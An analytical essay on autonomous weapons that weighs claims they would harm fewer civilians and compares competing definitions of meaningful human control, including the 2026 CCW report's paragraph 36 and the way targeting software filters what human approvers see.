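For forces that do try to spare civilians, the evidence partly supports Arkin's first premise. The soldiers in Kunar thought they were defending themselves, and a machine could have waited or flown closer. Lewis and Ilachinski also found that some air strikes made in self-defence continued after the danger had passed. But in the New York Times sample, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes that the military had planned far in advance. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes a strike in Raqqa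 that killed at least seven civilians after coalition forces had watched the building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests.

Remotely piloted drones offer a rough test of whether attackers who are in no danger harm fewer civilians. One study of Afghanistan found that drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, according to CNA, which blames a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information. The result applies to one period of one war, and the drones may have flown harder missions. Still, it counts against the expectation that removing the shooter's fear for his own life would greatly reduce civilian casualties.

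A strike in Uruzgan in February 2010 shows how this can happen. A drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours as they drove to a point 12 kilometres from the American troops they supposedly threatened. Imagery analysts told the crew that children were present, but the ground force never heard this. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The crew was safe, but the troops it supported were not, and an army would often use robots to protect troops in that kind of danger.

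### Whether software would make fewer mistakes

Arkin has a good point about confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. In November 2016, an American task force looking for an explosives factory near Raqqa took white bags in a compound for ammonium nitrate, and then took reflections from a building for secondary explosions. The compound was probably a cotton gin. Software need not have this bias, but it would have to recognise a Syrian cotton gin from the air, and it might have made the same mistake if its training images had included few of them. An ordinary camera also can't see through a roof. Arkin hopes for sensors such as wall-penetrating radar, which would help only if small, cheap weapons could carry them.

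Machines can also fail to combine the information they have. In April 2003, a US Patriot air defence battery in Iraq classified an American fighter jet as a ballistic missile. A radar plane had already reported the jet as friendly, but the Patriot system did not match that report to its own track. An operator switched the launchers to operate mode without checking the track, and seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. CNA stresses that people had made mistakes before the software did. Planners had not set up corridors for returning aircraft, and the operator had not been monitoring available information, including reports that the jet was friendly.

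Recognition software is also brittle, as the tests on camouflaged vehicles showed, and every weapon with the same software can fail in the same way. Suppose 1,000 drones each make one attack. If each has a separate 1% chance of attacking wrongly, there will be about ten wrongful attacks. If instead there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that makes every drone attack wrongly, the average is still ten, but the possible outcomes are none or a thousand. A fault on the battlefield would rarely affect every attack. The software might mistake only one kind of tractor for a target, but every drone using it could repeat that mistake until someone noticed.

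Shared software also makes mistakes easier to correct, because engineers can send a fix to every weapon at once. Armies learn more slowly. US forces in Iraq changed their checkpoint tactics in 2005 and harmed fewer civilians, but according to CNA they did not apply the lessons in Afghanistan, where the same problems were occurring. But someone has to find a fault before engineers can fix it. In the files Khan obtained, the military recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the cases it accepted, and its reviewers interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two.

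An enemy will also study the rules to exploit them. In 2003, Iraqi forces placed equipment in protected sites and misused the Red Crescent symbol. A governor that never permits an attack near a hospital gives the enemy a safe place to put its equipment, while one that permits exceptions must determine whether the hospital has lost its legal protection. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest software that recognises protected symbols and alerts a person, because a symbol doesn't settle the legal question. Human pilots face the same problem, and Arkin can fairly argue that a machine is better able to wait.

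Proportionality is harder to program than a list of protected places. The governor's damage table needs a number for military necessity, which people supply before the mission. A bridge that was vital at dawn might be useless by noon because the enemy has already crossed it. There is also no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Khan reports that the US military has no precise definition of a proportionate strike, and that much depends on what the approving officer reasonably believes.

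Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that armies already do much of this with numbers. American planners use a computer estimate of civilian casualties and a "noncombatant cutoff value", above which they normally abandon the target. A machine could enforce such a limit more consistently than a tired officer. I think the main weakness is the estimate of who is present. If nobody has detected the family in the basement, the calculation will be wrong however well the machine does it.

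### Fewer mistakes per attack, more attacks

Even a machine that made fewer mistakes could kill more civilians, because the total also depends on how often an army attacks:

wrongful attacks = number of attacks × share that are wrongful

Halving the rate of wrongful attacks reduces their total only if the number of attacks less than doubles. For example, if soldiers make 100 attacks and 10% are wrongful, there are 10 wrongful attacks, but there are 25 if autonomous weapons make 500 attacks and 5% are wrongful. The number of deaths also depends on how many people each wrongful attack kills, so small warheads would reduce deaths.

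Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser and co-author of the CNA study on AI, thinks this has already happened with precision weapons. He told Khan that the military uses them "so we can make attacks that maybe we couldn't do before", such as strikes in city streets, rather than to lower the risk to civilians. Automated guidance might have a similar effect. The Ukrainian unit that now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week has increased its rate about sevenfold. If an army's attacks grew that much, its error rate would have to fall to a seventh of what it was to keep the number of wrongful attacks level, assuming the new targets were no further from civilians than the old ones.

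More attacks do not always mean more civilian deaths overall. A drone strike may replace an artillery barrage that would have killed more people, or help end a battle sooner. A fair count would include the deaths the extra attacks prevented, which are much harder to establish than the deaths they caused. Arkin mentions the worry that robots could make it easier to go to war, and says he has answered it elsewhere, but his argument about how machines behave in battle can't show how often governments will use them.

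### Comparing the machine with a soldier who has the same software

Arkin compares autonomous weapons with soldiers as they are now. But an army with software good enough to choose targets could also give it to a soldier as a decision-support system. Removing the soldier would be justified only if the software alone killed fewer civilians than a soldier using it.

Suppose an army comes across 1,000 vehicles that are not lawful targets. A soldier alone would wrongly attack 100 of them, and the software alone would wrongly attack 50. If an attack requires both to identify the vehicle as a target, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 5 wrongful attacks remain. If the soldier simply accepts whatever the software recommends, there are still 50. The real number would probably fall in between, because both rely on the same video and people often trust machines too much. Requiring both also means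 the army would attack fewer real targets. If each recognises 90% of real targets, and their misses are unrelated, both will recognise only 81%.

Lewis and Ilachinski propose several tools of this kind. One would warn the crew when people enter the target area, and another would detect that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew was following. Better procedures can help too. In Afghanistan, changes that followed CNA's analysis reduced civilian harm by 20% within a year, and CNA found no sign that the missions suffered. An autonomous weapon should have to harm fewer civilians than soldiers who have these tools and procedures.

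Sometimes a soldier using the same software can't approve each target, because missiles are arriving too fast for a sailor to review or a pilot's communications link is jammed. The alternative to an autonomous weapon may then be a less precise weapon or no attack at all. This makes the case for autonomy stronger, especially at sea or in the air, where there are usually fewer civilians to mistake for targets.

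### The data that would settle the question

Lewis and Ilachinski define the rate of civilian harm as the share of strikes that harm civilians. To compare autonomous weapons with soldiers, an army would need that rate for the weapons, for soldiers using the software and for soldiers without it, all on similar missions in similar places. It would also need the total number of attacks, the number of civilians harmed in each, and evidence from the ground about who was really there.

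An army could first test the software without letting it fire, by running it on live video while people made the decisions, recording what it would have attacked, and checking the disputed cases afterwards. This would give a fairly good measure of how accurately the software identifies targets, but it would not show whether commanders would order more attacks once they had the weapon.

In 2018, CNA asked states to compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. It is not clear that any military has published one. The study of drones and manned aircraft in Afghanistan shows that such a comparison is possible, but people chose the targets for both kinds of aircraft.

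The existing figures on attacks by humans are also poor. In its annual report for 2020, the Pentagon admitted to 23 civilian deaths that year and wrongly accepted responsibility for 50 earlier deaths, most of them in strikes by allies, according to The Intercept (2021). After a strike on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in 2016, the military concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died, while Khan's reporting found more than 120. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) notes that the Pentagon acknowledged child casualties in 27% of the incidents it accepted, against 62% in the sample investigated on the ground. An autonomous weapon could make this problem worse if its own video were the only evidence of what it hit.

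### Whether a state would have to use the more accurate weapon

If autonomous weapons proved more accurate, using them might become a duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. CNA argues that a lower rate of mistaken attacks could make using an autonomous weapon one of those precautions. Arkin makes a similar argument on moral grounds. He points out that Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, has described a moral imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities, and he finds it inconsistent to ban autonomous weapons before research has shown whether they would protect civilians better.

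Precision munitions are a limited analogy for autonomous weapons. They improve aim, but Lewis and Ilachinski observe that this does not help when an attacker has mistaken civilians for a target. An autonomous weapon would have to be better at identifying targets, which is much harder to demonstrate than better aim.

The legal duty is also limited to the means an attacker actually has, and lawyers do not usually read it as an obligation to buy new weapons. It would apply only to missions for which the army had good evidence that the machine did better. If a soldier with the same software did better than the machine, the duty would be to use the soldier instead. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2025) cites an argument that the duty to take constant care of civilians already includes trying to use AI to inform the people who plan attacks. That argument supports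 decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons.

Article 57 also applies to one attack at a time. A commander with two weapons and one target might have to choose the autonomous weapon because it is less likely to harm civilians. A government deciding whether to buy 10,000 of them has to consider how many more attacks its commanders would then order. It could reasonably refuse to buy them even if its commanders would be obliged to use them in individual attacks. Some critics would refuse even if total deaths were certain to fall, because they object to machines deciding to kill.

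## What meaningful human control requires

Almost all governments, including those that oppose new rules, agree that people should control autonomous weapons. In September 2026 Russia said it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions. It also called human control an important part of complying with the laws of war, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Agreeing on human control resolves very little if each state can decide what it means.

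### Where the phrase comes from

In March 2013 a British minister told Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. In a paper the next month, the British campaign group Article 36 asked what that promise involved and called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Diplomats soon took up the phrase.

Heather Roff, an American political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. Most people reject a machine that uses force with no human control at all. The word "meaningful" also excludes cases where a person presses a fire button because a computer prompts him to, without understanding what is happening, since most people doubt that he is really in control.

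The laws of war already require people to judge each attack. Article 36 (2016) argued that the phrase "meaningful human control" is still needed because armies could interpret "an attack" more and more broadly, until the human judgement became meaningless. For example, if an army treats a whole day of strikes by a hundred drones as one attack, a single decision in the morning covers everything the drones hit.

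Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call "meaningful human control" a placeholder that states still have to define, and they begin with its purposes. Control should let a person stop a malfunction before it kills civilians, make someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives. A weapon could let a person stop malfunctions and still leave those decisions to the machine.

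### What the user has to know

Roff and Moyes list four things that control requires:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person judges and acts in time, and someone could still intervene in time.
- Someone is accountable to a certain standard.

A weapon that selects its own targets could meet all four conditions, since none requires a person to approve each strike. But the list sets no numerical thresholds for how predictable a weapon must be or how quickly someone must be able to stop it.

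Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose a somewhat less demanding standard in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Under their standard, the operator must consciously decide to use the weapon and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Engineers must also have designed and tested the weapon properly, and the armed forces must have trained its operators.

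Horowitz and Scharre worry that some definitions are so strict that people would rarely have had meaningful control of any weapon. An artillery crew can't call back a shell, but few people would say that the crew has no control over its gun. Horowitz and Scharre therefore allow a person to give up the ability to intervene after launch, provided the decision to launch was good enough. Roff and Moyes also want a person to be able to intervene after launch. That ability matters much more for a weapon that flies for hours than for a shell that lands in thirty seconds.

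### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven take a different approach, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons, even if she could not have done otherwise at that moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this idea to machines by setting two conditions.

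Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher but has a strong reason to wait if a school bus drives past. A weapon tracks that reason if it would hold its fire when the bus appeared. If it would fire anyway, it fails to track the reason, even if no bus comes and the strike goes as planned. A landmine tracks almost nothing, because it explodes whether a child or a soldier steps on it.

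Tracing means that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others can rightly hold her responsible for them. An army cannot meet this condition by naming a responsible officer who has no idea how the weapon behaves. (Whether anyone can fairly bear the blame for a machine's mistake is a larger question about responsibility.)

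The tracking and tracing conditions do not require a human in the loop, so a very good autonomous weapon could be under more control, in this sense, than a remotely piloted one with an inattentive pilot. This is the theory's main attraction for engineers, who can try to build responsiveness into a machine, but it will trouble anyone who thinks the point of control is that a human decides. The tracking condition is also hard to test, because someone must first list the relevant reasons, which in war include surrender, wounds, nearby civilians and a target that no longer matters.

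### Control before, during and after launch

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate focuses too much on the person who fires the weapon. Modern air forces spread control across an organisation. A pilot who releases a guided bomb over a set of coordinates may never see the target, and relies on the analysts who found it, the lawyers who reviewed it and the planners who chose the weapon.

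*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts practical controls into three kinds. A military can limit the weapon by restricting its targets, area and running time. It can control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. It can also arrange how people work with the weapon, so that somebody supervises it and can step in. More of one kind of control can partly make up for less of another. For example, a ship's gun needs less supervision over open sea than in a harbour.

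iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on these weapons, uses the term "boxed autonomy" for a weapon confined in time and space. It points out that this confinement can contain the harm a weapon does but does not make the weapon more predictable within those limits. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, says that human intervention while the weapon is operating may be necessary to remedy shortcomings in its development or activation.

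Accounts that spread control across stages describe real armies better than accounts that give it to a lone operator. They also make it easier for everyone to assume that someone else has checked. Many people took part in the decision to strike the convoy in Uruzgan, but the analysts' warning about children never reached the ground force.

### "Appropriate" judgment in Washington and Geneva

The Pentagon's directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". According to the Congressional Research Service's primer, this requirement means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. American officials describe "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level varies with the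 weapon and the situation. The wording therefore permits a weapon that selects its own targets with nobody watching, if the people who approved and launched it exercised appropriate judgment.

The CCW's drafting group long used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which keeps the American flexibility but adds the word "control". Pakistan explained the two terms in September 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the civilian harm would be excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, suspending it or changing its target.

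Most of the argument since then has been about indirect control, such as setting a weapon's limits before launch. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegations whether indirect control could ever be enough. Human Rights Watch (2025) agreed that the law doesn't require absolute control, but said it could not answer properly until someone explained what "direct" and "indirect" meant. In 2026 the ICRC answered that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which does not always require direct control of the weapon itself.

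### Why the order of three words mattered

In the last week of talks, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" would no longer clearly apply to "control". In the United Nations transcript, Pakistan warned that readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. It argued that control is always human because only people set a weapon's area, duration and target profile.

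Britain supported the change because it thinks human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need. Israel supported it because it thought the old order suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Norway was very sceptical because it regarded the old wording as already a major concession, but was willing to consider the new order if the rest of the text preserved what Norway meant by human control. The adopted report uses the phrase "control and human judgment".

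Delegations also argued about a sentence allowing people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use will be lawful. Pakistan objected that this determination could replace control. A commander could meet the requirement by concluding in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if he had no means of restraining it. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. Israel, by contrast, objected that the law does not require a human determination for each use.

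Ireland offered different wording, under which people would remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore thought this demanded constant control and gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway disagreed, saying that a person must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires it, but need not be involved at other times. Norway also argued that a decision before launch is not always enough, because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess when circumstances change.

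### The measures in paragraph 36

Paragraph 36 of the September 2026 report lists the practical measures behind the general requirement. The table compares them with the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| General requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law to comply with | International law, especially the laws of war | International law applicable in armed conflict |
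| Chain of command | Responsible chain of command; a human assesses legal duties; due regard for ethics | Chain of command kept; ethics dropped |
| Foreseeable effects | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Number of engagements dropped |
| Kind of target | Military objects only | Dropped |
| Changes made by the weapon | No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Sources conflict |
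| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | No reported deletion |

A responsible chain of command means that identifiable people give the orders and assess whether an attack is lawful. This was the least controversial measure, though Israel wanted to separate it from the assessment of legal and ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists ethics and the design and development of the weapons among the subjects dropped from the final text.

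The limits on scale exist so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects. Norway, Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements. Norway conceded that the broader term "scale of the operation" already covered it, but argued that requiring new authorisation after a certain number of strikes is a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intentions. Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the June 2026 draft and reported that the limit is missing from the final version.

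The restriction to military objects was already gone by July. The ICRC had asked for a clause limiting the weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank remains a military objective however long the weapon has been flying, while a civilian bus carrying soldiers can stop being one when they get off.

The December draft also barred a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, "including through real-time machine learning". A drone sent to destroy tanks on one road, for example, could not switch to attacking trucks on another. Later wording required a person to carry out or authorise each such change. Israel found this too strict and proposed prohibiting only changes that would violate the laws of war. Hankyoreh 21 lists the safeguard on mission parameters among the deletions. But according to a United Nations transcript,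 hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said it understood a paragraph 36(d) on mission parameters not to rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. The group may have removed the paragraph that evening, or a weaker version may have survived.

The list's opening words matter as much as the measures. Under the December wording, states "should ensure" control through measures that included these. In September, Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC regarded every measure as a minimum, but Canada, South Korea, the United States and Israel did not accept that states had to apply them all. Norway admired the chair's compromise because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This ambiguity helped the group reach consensus, but an officer reading the list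 might not know whether he had to follow it.

The report also omits a requirement, found elsewhere in the draft, that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel said some of these terms were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions, describing traceability, for example, as recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye thought absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. Moon A-young of PEACEMOMO, a Korean peace group, told Hankyoreh 21 that the deletion makes it harder to work out what went wrong after an accident. The deletion also weakens control beforehand, since predictability is first on Roff and Moyes's list.

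Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute, but the report still keeps a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, treats that understanding as part of meaningful human control.

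### Three cases

The accounts are easier to compare on particular weapons:

- **A missile battery under saturation attack.** Thirty missiles and attack drones arrive within a minute. The battery's software tracks them and fires interceptors automatically. If the crew had to approve the launches one after another, it would have two seconds for each.
- **A drone over a town.** A commander releases a drone with four small bombs to look for military trucks. Jamming has cut its radio link, and it will search by itself for six hours.
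- **Rapid approvals.** Software marks a target on a video feed, and an operator has ten seconds to approve or refuse the strike before the next target appears.

The verdicts below apply each account's wording to these cases. They are not rulings by its authors.

| Account | Missile battery | Drone over a town | Rapid approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Probably controlled | Not controlled | Probably not controlled |
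| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled | Not controlled if people live there | Depends on what the operator already knows |
| Tracking and tracing | Controlled if it spares friendly and civilian aircraft | Not controlled with current software | Depends on whether refusals follow the facts |
| Control across stages | Controlled if planners cleared the airspace | Only with much tighter limits | Depends on earlier checks |
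| American wording | Permitted | Not ruled out | Permitted |
| Paragraph 36 | Permitted | Doubtful, but no fixed limit forbids it | Usually does not apply |

The missile battery is the easiest case because its crew can know nearly everything relevant before switching it on. Missiles are military objectives by nature, the raid lasts a minute, and the crew can turn the battery off afterwards. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who otherwise want strict control, would accept a human veto for systems that defend against incoming munitions. Treating thirty interceptions as one decision does little harm here because the same facts justify all of them.

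Control is hardest when an aircraft appears where none should be. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an American jet without using a radar plane's report that the jet was friendly. The operators could switch the battery off, so they had formal control. But the battery failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to that report, the strongest reason not to fire. Horowitz and Scharre would add that the people in charge lacked information they needed.

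The six-hour drone fails Roff and Moyes's test both because the commander's information about the town goes out of date and because nobody can intervene. The streets may be empty under a curfew at dawn and hold a market by ten o'clock. Horowitz and Scharre don't require intervention, but the commander cannot ensure that strikes will be lawful without knowing who will be beside the trucks. He may still satisfy the tracing condition, because if he understands the drone's failings and releases it anyway, he is plainly answerable.

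In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, control depends partly on how good the machine is. If the drone could reliably recognise a surrendering driver, a crowd and a military truck carrying wounded soldiers, it would meet the tracking condition even over a busy town. The theory's critics think no improvement in the machine can replace a person's decision. The commander would still know nothing about any particular strike, so Roff and Moyes could still object, as could anyone who wants a moral agent to decide each death.

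Until such software exists, human control depends mostly on limits on the mission. An army could confine the drone to one closed road for twenty minutes, allow it one strike, and require a new authorisation for the next. If the drone then mistook delivery vans for army trucks, it would hit one van instead of four before anyone reconsidered. Paragraph 36 calls for limits on time and area, but as the ICRC acknowledged of the draft, the measures set no maximum for either. A state could name six hours and one town as its limits.

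Of the three cases, rapid approvals come closest to Roff and Moyes's picture of someone pressing a button on a computer's prompt, even though a person approves every strike. Whether the approval is informed depends largely on what the operator saw before the ten seconds began. If he has followed a truck for an hour and seen soldiers load it with shells, he can make an informed decision in two seconds, but if he first sees the truck when the software marks it, he has little to go on beyond that marking. The tracking test is whether he would refuse the strike if a child stood beside the truck. If he approves everything because he has no time to look, his presence adds nothing. He also cannot weigh information that the software never put on his screen. Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes.

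Paragraph 36 probably would not cover this case, because its measures apply to weapons that can identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human being", and here a human intervenes each time. But paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, so a system with an automatic mode might count as an autonomous weapon even while an operator approves its strikes. If the system has no such mode, an army can avoid every measure in paragraph 36 by adding a ten-second approval, which gives it a reason to keep a person in the loop without giving that person time to think.

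### The objection that the phrase is too vague

According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States objected in May 2025 that the drafting group's phrase was too vague, and Austria replied that its content follows from existing law. The three cases partly support the American objection. An officer who knows only that he must keep meaningful control cannot tell whether ten-second approvals are allowed, and experts would give him different answers. This is especially serious if he could be imprisoned for a breach, because people should know in advance what criminal law forbids.

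Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" can point out that law often relies on open-ended standards. The proportionality rule forbids "excessive" civilian harm without setting a number of acceptable deaths, and precautions need only be "feasible". Drivers must take due care, though no statute lists every careless way to drive. A precise rule can also be easy to evade. If a treaty required ten seconds of human review, armies would provide exactly ten seconds, even when a decision needed longer.

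The comparison with careless driving is of limited help, because that standard gets its content from thousands of court decisions. Very few attacks reach a court, and much of the evidence about them is secret, so the meaning of human control would have to come mainly from military manuals, legal reviews and agreed lists of measures. This is why the wording of paragraph 36 matters so much.

States also disagree on whether "meaningful human control" is a legal standard. Israel regards judgement and control as possible means of complying with the laws of war, not as a rule of their own. Türkiye recorded its view that the references to them create no new legal standard. The ICRC also denies that control over a weapon's effects is a new rule, but thinks existing law already requires it. If it does, it is fair to ask what the phrase adds. Article 36's point about the size of an attack is probably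 the best answer. The duty to judge each attack already exists, but without some further rule an army can stretch one attack over six hours and a whole town.

Meaningful human control is also less vague than its many definitions suggest. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), from the German parliament's research service, lists five criteria: understanding the system, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervention and attribution of responsibility. These overlap heavily with the four that Article 36 proposed ten years earlier. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a person must know about each strike and whether someone must be able to stop the weapon after launch.

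States could settle much of that by combining a general standard with a few firm limits, as traffic law combines due care with speed limits. Investigators would struggle to prove that a commander understood his drone badly, but they could often establish from its records that it flew for six hours when the limit was one, or struck four times on a single authorisation. In 2026, however, the group dropped from its draft both the limit on engagements and the traceability requirement, which would have obliged armies to keep such records.

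## How a system that filters options limits the person who approves

Even when an army has a person approve every strike, software can determine most of what that person sees. Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets, and a person then decides. These systems filter what the person sees in several steps, each of which leaves out some options or information.

### From sensor data to a yes or no

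In the earlier invented example, software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% scans a million people, 20,000 of whom are combatants. One of the civilians might repair mobile phones, with some fighters among his customers.

The army first collects records. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the Israeli directorate that produces targets combines drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data, open sources and the movements of individuals and groups. Records like these would show that the repairman often talks to fighters, but might not show that they talk about cracked screens. If nobody recorded that fact, no later step can restore it.

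Software turns each person's records into a score. A repairman gets 83 out of 100 because of his contacts, and so does a fighter who carries messages for his commander. An officer who sees only the scores cannot tell that one of them has an innocent explanation.

The software then drops everyone who scores below a threshold, say 80. In this example it flags 27,800 people and drops 972,200, including 2,000 combatants. The officer will not see the other repairman across town, who scored 79 and is plainly harmless, though his case might have made her doubt the first one. She also may not know who set the threshold. If commanders want more targets, they can lower it to 70, and the new files will look much like the old ones. Sylvia (2025) points out that a high threshold would reduce deaths from misidentification if the system is good, while a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

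Nobody can read 27,800 files in a morning, so the software ranks them. A repairman who sleeps at the same address every night could rank above a senior commander who keeps moving. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, cites the defence analyst Peter Layton's warning that AI favours easier targets and things it can count. An officer who starts at the top of the list does not see how the files would rank by military importance.

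The person who approves a strike sees only a summary of each target. The Cove describes a scenario in which a recommendation arrives at 2.47 a.m. with a confidence score of 0.94, and the commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike. An allied intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours building a picture of the target's habits, but the commander has never met its members, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice. If anyone in the cell had doubts at hour nine, the commander cannot tell from the score. A score of 0.94 also does not necessarily mean that 94% of such recommendations are right, because that depends on the base rate as well.

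The summary of the repairman might contain a photograph, an address, his score, a count of his contacts with fighters and an estimate of who else is in the building. The officer then approves or rejects the strike. The log records her decision but may not record what the software left out of the summary.

Human staffs also filter information, but a commander can call an analyst and ask what she left out. Software has the advantage that it can store every record it discards, but this helps only if its designers made it keep those records and gave someone a way to look at them.

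### Where a shortlist falls on Sharkey's scale

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted a scale of human supervision from research on how people oversee machines. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes five levels:

1. A person thinks through the target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets, and a person chooses among them.
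3. Software picks a target, and a person must approve it.
4. Software picks a target, and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software picks the target and attacks without a person.

A machine-made shortlist belongs at level 2 of Sharkey's scale. He would accept that level only if the person has the time and attention to consider whether each target is lawful and worth attacking. Ranked lists worry him most because people tend to take whatever is at the top. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules based on a slightly modified version of the scale. The level the law requires for each use would depend on the mission, the place and how the weapon works.

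The same software can move from level 2 to level 3 within a day, depending on how an officer uses it. If she spends an hour comparing three plans, she is choosing among them, which is level 2. If she opens files one at a time and says yes or no to each, she is approving the machine's picks, which is level 3, even though those picks come from a list of thousands.

Sharkey's levels classify what a person does with the options she receives, but don't measure how many good ones the software has already removed. His account of human reasoning is more relevant to that problem, because it describes how people quickly build a confident story from the evidence in front of them and ignore what is missing. A man firing a rifle may seem hostile until someone looks around and sees the wolf that is after his goats. More time would help an officer who can look around, but an officer who sees only a summary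 on a screen may have no way to find the missing evidence.

### When the best option is not on the screen

Let S be the full set of available options and S′ the set that the software shows. Give each option a value by the officer's own standards, counting both the military gain and the harm to civilians. Filtering then costs even a perfect decision-maker:

loss = best value in S − best value in S′

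Suppose the target really is a militant, and the software offers three plans for striking him tonight. The values are invented.

| Option | Value | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a large bomb on his house | −40 | Yes |
| Fire a small missile at his house | 10 | Yes |
| Hit his car in a crowded street | −20 | Yes |
| Wait until he drives out of town alone | 60 | No |

The best plan on the screen is the small missile, so the loss is 60 − 10 = 50. An officer who hurriedly picks the car loses another 30. Better training or more rest could recover the 30 but not the 50, because she cannot choose a plan she doesn't know about.

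A reject button lets the approver refuse when every plan is worse than doing nothing, but it doesn't let her choose to wait. Waiting requires keeping a drone over the target until he leaves town, and if she rejects the strike, the drone may go elsewhere.

Filtering can still leave the officer better off than having no help. There may be hundreds of combinations of weapon, time and direction, and she may be able to compare only three. If the best of three random options would be worth −10 on average, a shortlist whose best option is worth 10 gains her 20, though she is still 50 short of the ideal option, worth 60. Her gain depends heavily on how the software ranks options. If planners have told it to find attacks that are possible within the hour, the shortlist will never include waiting until tomorrow, however good that option is.

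### What an approval adds

The other limit concerns whether the target is who the software has flagged him as. An approval makes a flag more trustworthy only if the reviewer tends to approve correct flags more often than false ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after review = odds after the machine's flag × the reviewer's likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the share of correct flags the reviewer approves divided by the share of false flags she approves. In the running example, 18,000 of the 27,800 flags are correct, or 65%, which gives odds of about 1.84 to 1. If she approves 95% of correct flags and 20% of false ones, the ratio is 4.75, and the odds that an approved flag is correct rise to about 8.7 to 1, or 90%. If she approves 99% of correct flags and 97% of false ones, the ratio is 1.02, and the odds barely change.

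| Review | Combatants approved | Civilians approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| Approves 95% of correct and 20% of false flags | 17,100 | 1,960 | 90% |
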